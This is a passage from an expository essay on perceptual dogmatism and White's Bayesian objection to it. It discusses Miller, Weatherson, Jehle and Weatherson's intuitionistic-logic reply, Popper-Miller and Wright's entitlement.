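Miller recommends Jeffrey conditioning for this purpose. Ordinary conditionalization would make h certain, so later evidence of a trick could hardly lower its probability. But Pryor insists that perceptual justification can be defeated.

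Miller shows that dogmatism is consistent with the laws of probability. But the same laws would let Jack raise his probability for having real hands to 0.99, when it should be 1/2. Miller accepts that what people already know can limit how they should respond to an experience, and he puts this limit outside the formal model. A dogmatist can add that Jack has positive reason to suspect a fake. That explains why Jack should stop at 1/2, but not why the woman should go to 0.99 when her own earlier opinions about how often such appearances mislead implied a probability of 0.978.

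### Learning what the evidence supports

Weatherson (2014) rejects conditionalization as a general rule in *Probability and Scepticism*. He compares it with the rule that, after learning e, a person should believe h if and only if she already believed e ⊃ h. Someone who followed that rule would settle all her conditionals at the beginning of inquiry, then only collect evidence and apply modus ponens. Weatherson finds this extremely implausible, because people sometimes can't see what a piece of evidence supports until they have it. Conditionalization imposes the same requirement on degrees of belief, since under it learning e never changes P(h|e).

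This is a serious complaint against conditionalization, at least for people who have never considered e. It gives less help to a philosopher who accepts dogmatism, because she knows in advance what the experience would support. White has a further argument that applies to her and does not use conditionalization at all. Suppose Moore is about to raise his arms. A "super-fake" hand looks like a hand and magically prevents observers from getting independent evidence that it isn't one. There are three possibilities:

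- No hands appear, and we are justified in believing that he has no super-fakes.
- Hands appear, but something about them is suspicious. We are again justified, because super-fakes would leave no such clue.
- Hands appear and nothing is suspicious. If dogmatism is true, we are justified in believing that they are hands, and so that they are not super-fakes.

We therefore know beforehand that, whatever happens, we will be justified in believing that he has no super-fakes. White holds that if we are justified in believing that we will be justified in believing something, we are already justified in believing it. If so, we had that justification before Moore moved, contrary to what the dogmatist supposed. Weatherson could reject White's principle, but it is hard to see why someone who already knows that every outcome will justify the same belief should have to wait for one of them.

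### Doubts about classical logic

In *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, Jehle and Weatherson (2012) try to avoid the theorem by questioning a step in its proof. The proof divides e ⊃ h into the cases where e is true and those where e is false. Intuitionistic logic does not allow this step because it does not count "e or not-e" as a logical truth. Some probability can then go to an undecided state, which could develop into e with h or e without h, and in which e ⊃ h does not yet hold. If "e and h" has probability x and the undecided state has the rest, P(e ⊃ h) is x, and learning e raises it to 1.

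Jehle and Weatherson add that a dogmatist only has to be a little unsure which logic is correct, without accepting intuitionistic logic, and they think nobody should be completely sure. Suppose the woman is 99% confident of classical logic and keeps the earlier figures on that assumption. On the assumption that intuitionistic logic is correct, she gives 1/2 each to "e and h" and the undecided state. Her probability for e ⊃ h then starts at 0.975 and rises to 0.978 when she looks.

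So the theorem fails, but before she had any experience of a hand, she was already 97.5% confident that she would not be misled, which is very nearly what White demanded. To start with real doubt about e ⊃ h, she would also need real doubt about classical logic. Smith argues in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism* (2017) that an altered form of the objection survives the move to intuitionistic probability.

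### From the same theorem to a different conclusion

Jehle and Weatherson note that Popper and Miller had already proved a stronger version of the theorem. But White does not share Popper and Miller's hostility to induction. He accepts that seeming to see a hand supports the belief that there is one, and argues only that this support depends on what the person was justified in believing beforehand.

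His argument also assumes less than Popper and Miller's. It uses only the fact that h entails e ⊃ h, not their disputed step 4, so the coin's second toss is no objection to it. His ceiling applies to the coin as well, since the probability of "two-headed" ended at 2/3, below the 3/4 that "tails or two-headed" had before the toss. Nobody objects to the ceiling there, because nobody thinks that a single head could justify belief in a two-headed coin regardless of one's prior opinion of the coin. The ceiling is controversial for perception because Pryor thinks that experience can justify belief without any such prior opinion.

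White's conclusion raises the question of where the earlier justification for e ⊃ h comes from. Weatherson uses this question to build an argument in the spirit of Hume. On this argument, we cannot know e ⊃ h without evidence, because it could turn out to be false, and we cannot know it from the evidence e, because e lowers its probability. If we cannot know it at all, we cannot know h either, since anyone who knew h could infer e ⊃ h. The argument threatens all knowledge that goes beyond the evidence. Weatherson thinks that anyone who wants to avoid this result and keep conditionalization has to accept that people can know some contingent facts about the world without evidence.

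Wright (2007) also opposes Pryor in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, and has proposed that people have an "entitlement" to some of their assumptions, a rational warrant that does not come from evidence. A dogmatist can fairly ask why someone who may trust e ⊃ h without evidence may not simply trust her eyes.
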